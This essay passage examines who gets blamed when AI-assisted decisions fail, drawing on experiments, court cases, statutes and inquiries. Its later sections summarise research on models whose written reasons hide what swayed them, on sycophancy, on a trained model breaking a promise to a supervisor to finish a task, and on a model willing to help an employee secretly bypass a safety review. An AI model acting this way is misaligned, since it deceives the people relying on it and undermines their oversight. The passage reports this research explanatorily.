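Nyilasy and colleagues' participants, by contrast, took more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI than with a human, though the two findings are compatible. They gave themselves 56 points of responsibility and Jo 64 when the partner was an AI, compared with 45 and 55 when the partner was human. They were easier on themselves than on Jo with either partner, but the gap was no larger with the AI, so at least in this experiment, they were not especially inclined to use the AI as an excuse.

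Members of the audience also differ in how much they trust machines. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, a small study with 48 participants, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) found that people who believed automation to be close to perfect blamed a human analyst less and the AI more for a flawed result. The same belief probably hurts a professional who overrides the AI, if Bernstein is right about why jurors were so hard on the radiologist. A director with great faith in the company's AI would then blame managers less for following it and more for overriding it, which in the invoice model makes managers defer to the system more.

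Nearly all the participants in these experiments were judging strangers. A manager's superiors know the manager, and they may have chosen or paid for the system themselves, so blaming it could mean blaming their own decision. They may also be more lenient than a jury. In Dong and Bocian's third experiment, when an AI was involved in a wrong, participants were more lenient towards a member of their own group than towards an outsider. A director may see the manager as a colleague who had bad luck with the software, but a customer who lost money has no such loyalty, so an AI system could protect a manager better inside the company than outside it.

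## How courts, insurers and inquiries treat the defence that the system decided

People who lose money because of a company's AI system usually sue the company, not the employee who relied on the system. A court may reject the defence that the system decided and make the company pay, while the company accepts the same excuse from its employee. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) distinguishes accountability, which makes a person's future depend on their present decisions, from liability, which gives the organizations that sell or use a system a reason to prevent harm. Court rulings, statutes and insurance policies mostly concern the firm, so inquiries into public failures give a better view of the people inside it.

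### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply itself linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt flew and applied in time, but Air Canada refused him the reduction, although an employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

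Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Fifteen months after the flight, it ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal member used the phrase "separate legal entity" to describe what Air Canada's argument about the chatbot amounted to, though commentators often attribute the phrase to the airline.

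The outcome was less novel than the publicity suggested. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) cites older cases in which courts held companies to what their computers had done. In one, a US appeals court bound an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued.

The case was also a weak test of what a well-prepared company could argue. An employee represented the airline, which offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless as well as that the information was false. McCarthy Tétrault's commentary suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot, or by citing a disclaimer in its terms of use. A company that can't blame the machine may still show that it chose and checked the machine carefully, much as boards after *Van Gorkom* bought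 letters to show that they had informed themselves.

The tribunal had no reason to ask who at Air Canada had approved the chatbot, and its ruling does not discuss that person.

### What California ruled out

California has since put the same principle into a statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and follows from IBM's 1979 rule about computers and management decisions, because if nobody can hold the computer accountable, the people and organizations behind it must be accountable.

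The ban is narrow. If a warehouse robot injures a visitor, the warehouse company may not argue that the robot acted on its own, but it may still argue that a forklift driver caused the accident, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the manufacturer was more at fault. The enacted text expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, although TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about the AI system.

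The law probably changed few outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the pending bill, found no example of a defendant who had used the argument successfully. The only attempt it cited was Air Canada's. The statute therefore mostly takes away a defence that companies might have hoped to use. Their remaining excuse is that another firm sold them a bad system, which shifts blame to a firm that can pay.

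Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Other states may pass similar laws.

### How Colorado divides the fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) goes further by addressing how a company and its supplier share the blame. It replaces the state's earlier AI law and covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, so no court has yet applied it. It governs automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Using such a system is no defence to liability under state or federal law. But if someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, section 6-1-1707 requires the court to divide fault between the system's developer and the company that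 used it (the deployer), according to how much each was at fault.

Suppose an employer's AI system unlawfully rejects an applicant, the damages are $100,000, and the court finds the developer 40 per cent at fault. The employer's share is $60,000. If its own recruiters had discriminated without an AI system, there would have been no developer to share the damages. Colorado law therefore doesn't excuse employers because the system decided, but it may still reduce what they owe because they used one. With these invented numbers, the reduction is as large as the manager's discount in the invoice example. It is unknown whether real courts will assign developers anything like 40 per cent of the fault.

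The developer is liable only if the employer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. An employer that adapts a hiring tool to its own purpose, perhaps for good reasons, is solely at fault for that use. Employers are therefore safest using the tool as expected, much as mock jurors treated doctors leniently for giving standard care.

Section 6-1-1707 also voids contract terms that require one party to cover liability for the other party's own discriminatory acts or omissions. A large vendor can't make a small customer pay for the vendor's discrimination, and an employer buying a system can't have the vendor agree to cover the employer's, though either may still buy insurance.

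Colorado's narrowed AI law may not survive in this form. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that it was negotiated under federal pressure, including an executive order critical of such state laws and a lawsuit challenging the earlier act on constitutional grounds.

### When the vendor says the manager decided

The largest American case on this question is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley and four other applicants over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday's hiring software, and that employers rejected them almost every time. They sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes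 the court's warning that distinguishing software from human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

In May 2025 the court let older applicants join a collective claim against Workday. The standard of proof at that stage was low. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

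Workday's latest filings, from 10 November 2026, reverse the usual defence by arguing that recruiters and hiring managers, not the software, decide whom to reject. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison holds up, it is a serious point against the claim that the software caused the rejections. The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

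If a hiring dispute reaches court and the manager says that the software screened the applicant out, the vendor has a strong incentive to produce records showing that the manager made the choice.

The case also shows how a shared system can make a company easier to sue. If 200 recruiters reject older applicants for their own reasons, each applicant may have to prove what one recruiter was thinking, but if all 200 use the same scores, the applicants can challenge the scoring. The court let the plaintiffs pursue the age claim as a group because they had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday now argues that the cases are too different to be handled as a group.

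*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) uses "retail bias" for the effects of one person's prejudices and "wholesale bias" for the effects of a system that treats a large group in the same way. A recruiter can excuse a wholesale error by saying that everyone else did the same, but the error can be very expensive for whichever company is held responsible.

### Insurance, indemnities and recognized standards

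Insurance can make relying on AI cheaper for a company, since it turns an unpredictable loss into a premium. Some insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries, damaged property and wrongs such as defamation, so the exclusions would not affect a company that loses money on a bad forecast.

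The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion that removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Berkley designed it for policies that include directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when somebody sues the people who run a company for how they ran it. Under the exclusion, a director who approves an AI system could lose protection that would have applied to the same decision made without one. But other insurers, including Munich Re and some at Lloyd's of London, sell policies that pay out if an AI system performs worse than promised. To price such a policy, the insurer has to examine how often the system fails, so the buyer may also learn how reliable it is.

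Vendors promise customers less protection than their marketing can suggest. From 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI output, subject to conditions. Those promises don't cover a customer whose AI system recommended the wrong supplier. Standard software contracts usually cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a company that pays $50,000 a year for a system that causes a $2 million loss could recover at most $50,000 from the vendor, even if its managers blame the vendor for the whole loss.

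Following a recognized standard could give a company a safe harbour like the one credit ratings once gave bond buyers, and legislators have disagreed about whether to allow it. Colorado's earlier act, passed by the Colorado General Assembly (2024), required courts to presume that a developer had used reasonable care if it had complied with the act, unless the state's attorney general showed otherwise. The state's 2026 law drops this presumption and provides that compliance does not excuse a breach of any other law. A Texas act in force since January 2026 is more generous. It protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

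SB 813, a California bill that was before a legislative committee in June 2025, would have gone further still by presuming that developers were not liable for harm from AI models certified by a state-approved private body. Under a rule like that, developers would have reason to buy a certificate even if certified systems were no more accurate than others. How well a certificate indicated accuracy would depend largely on whether the certifier measured errors or checked paperwork.

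So far, companies have little legal reason to prefer an AI system's mistakes to their employees' mistakes, because they generally pay for both. Using AI can save them money if they share fault with a developer or qualify for a safe harbour, but it can also cost them more through group lawsuits and insurance exclusions. Which effect is larger depends on the state and the contract.

### The "mutant algorithm"

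Governments have less to fear from insurers than companies do, but they face voters and inquiries. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. In England, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to turn teachers' rankings of pupils into grades, relying heavily on each school's past results. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, had directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades, as far as possible, close to that of earlier years.

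The A-level results came out on 13 August, and almost 40 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. An excellent pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a university place because of earlier pupils' results. After four days of protests, Ofqual and the government accepted the teachers' grades instead. On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

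The model had done roughly what ministers asked for. For the country as a whole, its grades were arguably more accurate than the teachers' grades, which had been generous. Under the teachers' grades, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to 38 per cent. But a pupil who stood to lose a place at medical school did not care about the national distribution, and each pupil could compare the model's grade with what their teachers expected. A uniform formula had protected the Army Corps of Engineers against hostile witnesses, but it did not protect Ofqual, because Ofqual's formula produced a visible injustice in nearly every school.

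Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned the day before Johnson's remark. The next day, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department, would leave early because the prime minister wanted new leadership. Williamson stayed in office for another year, until a reshuffle in September 2021, and received a knighthood in 2022. Johnson's excuse may have worked for ministers because a separate body had built the model, so they, unlike the officials closest to it, could condemn it without appearing to condemn their own work.

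### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not supply payslips to explain a discrepancy, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year. For example, a person might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treated them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which they had claimed benefits, and demanded money they did not owe.

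Before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The government still defended the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government gave up the debts, refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million in the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

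Few of the people responsible tried to blame the computer. Ministers pointed out that earlier governments had also averaged incomes. Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, said he had relied on his department's advice that it needed no new legislation. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, rejected that excuse and found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the change in the legal advice. Morrison disputed the finding and chose to leave parliament in February 2024.

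Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department that operated Robodebt, resigned from a senior defence post two weeks after the Royal Commission's report. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that she and eleven other current or former officials had broken the civil service's code of conduct 97 times between them. It could fine or demote only those still in the civil service. No minister lost office over Robodebt while it was running, and the Royal Commission reported about eight years after the scheme began. By then, several of the people it criticized had moved to other jobs, which protected them at least as well as blaming the algorithm could have.

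### A football match that never happened

The most recent of these failures ended a career within days. In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, largely on advice from West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence referred to trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had taken place.

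Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told members of parliament that the force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter, explaining that the fictitious match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. A police inspectorate report, published the same day as the letter, found other errors and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired two days later.

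The AI error alone does not explain why he lost his job. He had given parliament false information, apparently without knowing it, and the inspectorate's criticism went well beyond Copilot. But naming the AI system clearly did not help him. The explanation might have sounded like bad luck in October, but in January it sounded like proof that he did not know how his own force worked. Public criticism fell on him and not on the employee who had used Copilot, which is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame.

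### Liability for the firm, cover for the person

In these cases, the excuse failed for organizations whenever a court ruled on it or the government conceded. For individuals the results were mixed:

| Case | The organization | People who lost their posts | People who kept theirs or left by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Paid C$812.02 | None known | Whoever approved the chatbot, as far as the ruling shows |
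| English exam grades | Withdrew the grades after four days | The head of Ofqual and the department's top civil servant | The education secretary, for another year |
| Robodebt | Gave up the debts and paid compensation | A former department head, years later | The ministers |
| West Midlands Police | Criticized by the inspectorate | The chief constable | The employee who used Copilot, as far as is known |

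Four cases can't show how often the excuse works, and they are a biased selection. Lawsuits are mostly against organizations, because injured people sue whoever can pay and employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. Inquiries follow disasters, but if a director accepts a manager's explanation that the forecasting system was wrong, there is no public record of it. The cases in which the excuse worked best therefore can't be counted.

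The excuse has generally failed for professionals who personally vouch for their work. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing invented cases that one of the lawyers had obtained from ChatGPT. That lawyer said he had not realized that ChatGPT could make cases up. The judge did not object to the use of AI itself, but a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its contents.

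Ordinary employees are harder to observe. Canadian HR Reporter's *It was the AI, not me* (2026) cites an IBM survey of 8,800 employees in which 43 per cent said that they take the blame when AI goes wrong. This suggests that using AI does not reliably protect employees from blame, but the survey did not establish whether they would have been blamed more or less for the same mistake without AI. Vanessa Lapointe, an employment lawyer whom the magazine interviewed, also warns against confusing blame with unfair discipline. She says employers should treat AI like any other work tool. She considers discipline appropriate if an employee copies an AI system's answer to a client without checking it, but distinguishes this from the case of a trained employee who followed the policy, used judgment and checked the information.

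Lapointe's advice shows how a firm's liability can protect its staff from blame. A company that expects to answer in court for its AI system will want to prove that it took care, so it approves certain tools, trains people and writes a procedure. An employee who follows the procedure can cite it if the system is wrong. The company then pays the customer and has little ground for disciplining the employee. This is reasonable as long as the procedure catches errors. A procedure that only requires ticking a box protects the employee from blame without protecting the customer from errors.

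It also means that laws like California's barely change the invoice manager's incentives. Even if a wrongly paid invoice costs the company the same amount whoever made the decision, the manager still gets less blame for an error made by following the system, and so can still gain by handing decisions to a less accurate system. To change that, the company would have to pass some of its loss on to the manager or refuse to accept the system's recommendation as an excuse.

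Passing the loss on can be unfair, because the person using the system often did not choose it. Adensamer and colleagues point out that many middle managers and civil servants remain responsible for their decisions after an employer introduces such a system, but must decide faster and check recommendations they may only partly understand. The executive who bought the system is often better placed to prevent its errors, but is further from each bad decision and usually decides whether to accept the manager's excuse.

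## Reasons written by language models and how superiors receive them

A superior deciding whether to accept a manager's excuse usually starts with the written record. A credit score or a fraud alert adds one line to that record, and the manager still has to explain why anyone should rely on it. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can also write the explanation. It can draft the memo, answer the director's objections and leave a dated record of the exchange, within minutes and at almost no cost. Conversation itself may also give managers some protection from blame, since those in the forecasting experiment used their excuse slightly more when they found the AI socially competent, though the evidence was weak.

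Reasons that are easy to write can support good decisions as well as bad ones. The payroll manager privately preferred the little-known firm but chose the market leader because a failure by the little-known firm would have been hard to explain. A manager who can use a language model to turn delivery records into a clear case in ten minutes has less need to decide defensively, but could get an equally fluent case for the market leader.

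### From the question to the file

If the manager asks a model to help choose between the two bidders, the wording of the question may reveal a preference. "Is there any reason not to pick the market leader?" may get a different answer from "Which firm is more likely to deliver on time?" The director may never see which question the manager typed.

The model then reads the bids and perhaps the manager's emails. Somebody could check quality here by phoning former customers to confirm the delivery records, but the manager may be using the model precisely to avoid such work. The model then recommends a firm and gives reasons. The manager can tell whether the reasons are coherent and fit what they already know, which tests their plausibility. A manager who dislikes the answer can argue with the model or ask again.

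Once the manager is satisfied, the model turns the answer into a memo. The director asks what would happen if the chosen firm went bankrupt, the model drafts a reply, and the director signs. Unless the director looks something up, he or she is again testing only whether the answer is plausible. The next test of the choice's quality is whether wages arrive on time, and even then nobody learns how the rejected firm would have done. A bank can compare thousands of credit scores with actual repayments, but there is no such record for a memo about one purchase.

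### Longer explanations and the same errors

People are poor at judging an answer by its explanation, at least outside their own field. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers also calculated the probability the model had assigned to each answer, which users do not normally see.

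When one right answer and one wrong answer were paired at random, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 per cent of pairs. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher in only about 60 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the model's explanations. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of how sure the model was. But people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54 per cent of pairs, against 57 per cent with no reasons).

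Most participants knew little about the subjects, so a director who has bought payroll software before may do better. The models were also much weaker than today's. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but readers may be no better at spotting the ones that remain.

When the researchers matched the wording to the model's own probability, so that it expressed doubt when the probability was low, people's ratings tracked accuracy more closely. Their final answers on the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew better when to distrust the model but had no better answer of their own.

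### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A director may also want to know whether the reasons in the memo are the ones that led to the recommendation. Researchers have tested this on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

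An early study of this kind, by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates between about 40 and 90 per cent. The models mentioned hints about the user's opinion 54 per cent of the time, one of the lowest rates for any type of hint.

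Young's keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the intermediate reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A manager normally copies only the answer into the memo, so the director would usually not learn that the manager's own opinion had tipped the result.

These percentages are rough. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the whole method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Another test is to delete a step and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models and found that the steps had little effect on most models' answers. But OpenAI's o4-mini, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, changed its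 answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks. Written reasons can therefore be the model's real ones, but a reader cannot tell from the prose whether they are.

An assistant may tailor a memo to a manager's opinion even if the manager never states it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, planted signs of a user's political or ethical leanings in emails, Slack messages and browsing history. Each model received this material in the user's message in some tests and retrieved it through a tool in others. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the material came through the tool, and when they had to infer the preference from raw messages rather than read a summary. The study did not cover purchasing, but a manager whose assistant reads the mailbox could get a memo tailored to a preference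 that neither the manager nor the director knows the assistant has inferred.

Changing the question is a better check than reading the model's explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma model was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about what a short piece of code would do. The names of two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. A full investigation costs a dollar or two.

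The director could do something similar by having the model compare the bids again with the firms' names removed. If the model's choice changed, the director would know that the memo's recommendation had really depended on the market leader's name. That recommendation could still be right, since a well-known name is some evidence of reliability.

### Models that agree with the person asking

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a simulated user repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions and argued for different ones. The model's accuracy under this pressure was 59.6 per cent, rising to 81.9 per cent when it had a standing instruction to put accuracy above agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence.

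Naveed and Fain also had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with different versions of the model. Participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it less. The quality of their final emails did not differ measurably between versions.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated responses to personal and workplace conflicts, and the ratings rose with mild support but fell once the agreement became excessive. People seem to prefer an assistant that agrees with them without making it obvious.

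Sycophantic advice does not always make decisions worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made economic choices, some after talking to an AI. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but choices moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and accuracy improved slightly on tasks with a correct answer. A deliberately more sycophantic version weakened this convergence without reversing it. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected people who leaned in opposite directions to end up further apart. A comparison with 102 other models showed no trend towards more sycophancy.

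Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from AI and discount it, while still learning from the facts and objections it raises. This is good evidence that consulting a model can improve a manager's choice even if its advice is slanted. It is less reassuring about the memo the manager sends to a director. The manager can allow for the slant because they know which way they were leaning when they asked. A director who sees only the finished text lacks that knowledge and cannot tell how many of the arguments are there because the manager wanted them.

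Training can also push models to favour what their grader rewards. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, rewards good outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model pursues the task or the grader's approval. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that had no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task whatever the consequences, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty.

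Researchers gave early and late versions of a model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

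No company sells these versions of o3, and a director reading a memo is not a training grader. But the result resembles the problem that Patil and colleagues described in people, who may learn to satisfy an evaluator's idea of good work. If a grader rewards text that looks correct, a model that tries to satisfy the grader will produce such text, and a director reading for plausibility will be slow to notice when it is wrong.

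### Asking again until the model agrees

A manager who dislikes a model's answer can ask again, which makes an eventual approval weaker evidence that the proposal is good. In an invented example, a model approves 80 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones, and half of all proposals are good. If the manager asks once and the model approves, the chance that the proposal is good rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

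Now suppose the manager asks up to five times, starting afresh each time, and files the first approval. Almost every good proposal gets an approval, but so do 83 per cent of the bad ones (1 − 0.7⁵). An approval on file now raises the chance that the proposal is good only to 55 per cent, although the memo may read the same. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that makes the same mistake every time would let fewer bad proposals through. A manager who argues back, as Naveed and Fain's simulated user did, might need fewer than five attempts.

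*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found a few users complaining that they could not trust its evaluations because it would validate any position. Only about 1.3 per cent of the discussions raised this, so most users either had not noticed or did not mind. However, a memo written by a model protects a manager only if the director accepts its reasoning, and a director who has seen a model reverse its answer in their own work has reason to discount it.

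The director can also ask a model directly. On the numbers above, one fresh answer is more informative than the manager's five. If the model approves, the chance that the proposal is good rises from 55 to 76 per cent, and if it objects, the chance falls to 26 per cent. The director should ask as an outsider. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of people's conduct and opinions with what the same models wrote to the people concerned. The replies were more agreeable or more non-committal than the independent judgments. They often softened outright disagreement to partial disagreement, but rarely changed it to agreement.

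A second model is only partly independent if it shares the first one's blind spots. Its review is more useful if the director gives it the original bids than if the director pastes in the manager's memo and asks whether it is convincing. Even the possibility of such a check makes it riskier for the manager to rely on a memo. Earlier advisers were harder to consult again, and a director who doubted a fairness opinion could hardly have commissioned another the same day.

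### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Managers who rely on a model can also lose respect, whether or not anything goes wrong. In four experiments with 4,439 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do see them that way. Their paper, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, compares AI with other kinds of help, so the penalty is not simply for needing help. According to an earlier poster on the project, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), observers rated AI users as lazier and less competent than people who had other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

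The penalty can apply even when the work is identical. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers of the same code rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower if they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

The freelance image workers whom Almog hired seem to have feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment. Almog let them choose a sentence of praise for their public feedback, about their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. When workers learned that the feedback would also show how much they had relied on the AI, the share choosing confidence more than doubled. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their strong records did not make them more willing to be seen following the AI.

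In the invoice example, a penalty of this kind can easily outweigh the protection from blame. A manager who errs on 9 per cent of invoices, with or without the system, avoids 40 units of blame per error by following it, or an average of 3.6 units per invoice. The manager benefits only when something goes wrong, but may suffer the social penalty every time somebody notices the AI. If each noticed use reduces the manager's reputation by more than 3.6 units, the manager is better off deciding alone.

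This gives managers a reason to use a model quietly, present the memo as their own and mention the AI only if the decision fails. Advice from a colleague in a meeting would be hard to trace, but as Almog points out, AI recommendations leave a lasting record that others can audit. A manager who reveals the AI only after a failure has to explain both why the decision failed and why they didn't mention the AI earlier.

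### How Deloitte lost its cover

Deloitte Australia found itself in roughly that position in 2025. The Australian government's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the firm in December 2024 to check whether the computer system behind a set of welfare rules worked as intended. The department accepted and published the 237-page report. Chris Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at the University of Sydney, then read in it that a colleague had written a book far outside her field. Rudge told reporters that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

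The report cited other non-existent works and contained an invented quotation from a judge and an inaccurate summary of *Amato*, the 2019 Federal Court case over a Robodebt debt. The department's letters show that it had assessed the case for using AI to analyse computer code and agreed to let Deloitte do so. Deloitte had also used AI to summarize the court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte apologized for the errors but did not at first tell the department that AI had probably contributed to them.

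The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, citing the quality of the report and Deloitte's breach of its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. In an apology dated 14 October 2025, Deloitte's chief executive took responsibility for the failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". A senator wanted the firm to refund the whole fee.

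Deloitte's findings may well be right, since a false footnote does not make an analysis of computer code wrong. But most readers could not check the code, whereas anyone could search for a book. An invented source can therefore make a sound report indefensible, while a bad recommendation with accurate footnotes may pass. The letters contain no complaint about the approved use of AI on the code, but they do not show whether anyone tested that part as closely.

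The department fared better than the firm because it could point to an adviser that had promised professional quality, make it repay money, and publish the firm's corrections. An official who had produced the same report with a chatbot would have had no firm to seek repayment from. In that respect, a consultant who uses AI protects an official more than AI alone does, provided the consultant's reputation survives.

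### What would make a model's advice defensible

A manager can cite little in defense of a decision based on a chatbot conversation that nobody authorized. Users of credit ratings and standard financial models were protected mainly by official endorsement and common use. Similar protections exist for language models, and some of them would also improve decisions.

An organization can approve a particular system, as the department did for code analysis. A manager who uses it can then cite the approval, and the people who approved it will find it awkward to call its use careless. But decisions improve only if somebody tested the system on the kind of question the manager is asking. A system approved to summarize contracts may not be able to choose suppliers.

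Fixed prompts, which ask the same question in the same words for every bidder, offer a more direct benefit because the manager can no longer slant the question. Naveed and Fain's results also suggest that a good standing instruction can prevent many errors under pressure. But a bad instruction will cause the same fault in every case. Karvonen and colleagues found that one model was willing to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review because of a line telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Managers who can choose their own settings may also drop the stricter instruction, since users liked that version least.

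A log protects the manager by showing that they consulted the system, but whether it improves decisions depends on what it contains. In the earlier example, a director who sees only the approval would put the chance that the proposal is good at 55 per cent. If the log shows that four refusals came first, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. A complete log therefore exposes a manager who kept asking until the AI approved, and protects one who asked once and accepted an unwelcome answer. But if superiors use logs to count how often each employee follows the AI, workers may reject good advice to look independent, as Almog found. Superiors would run less of that risk by reviewing the questions and answers behind a sample of decisions than by ranking staff by their reliance on the AI.

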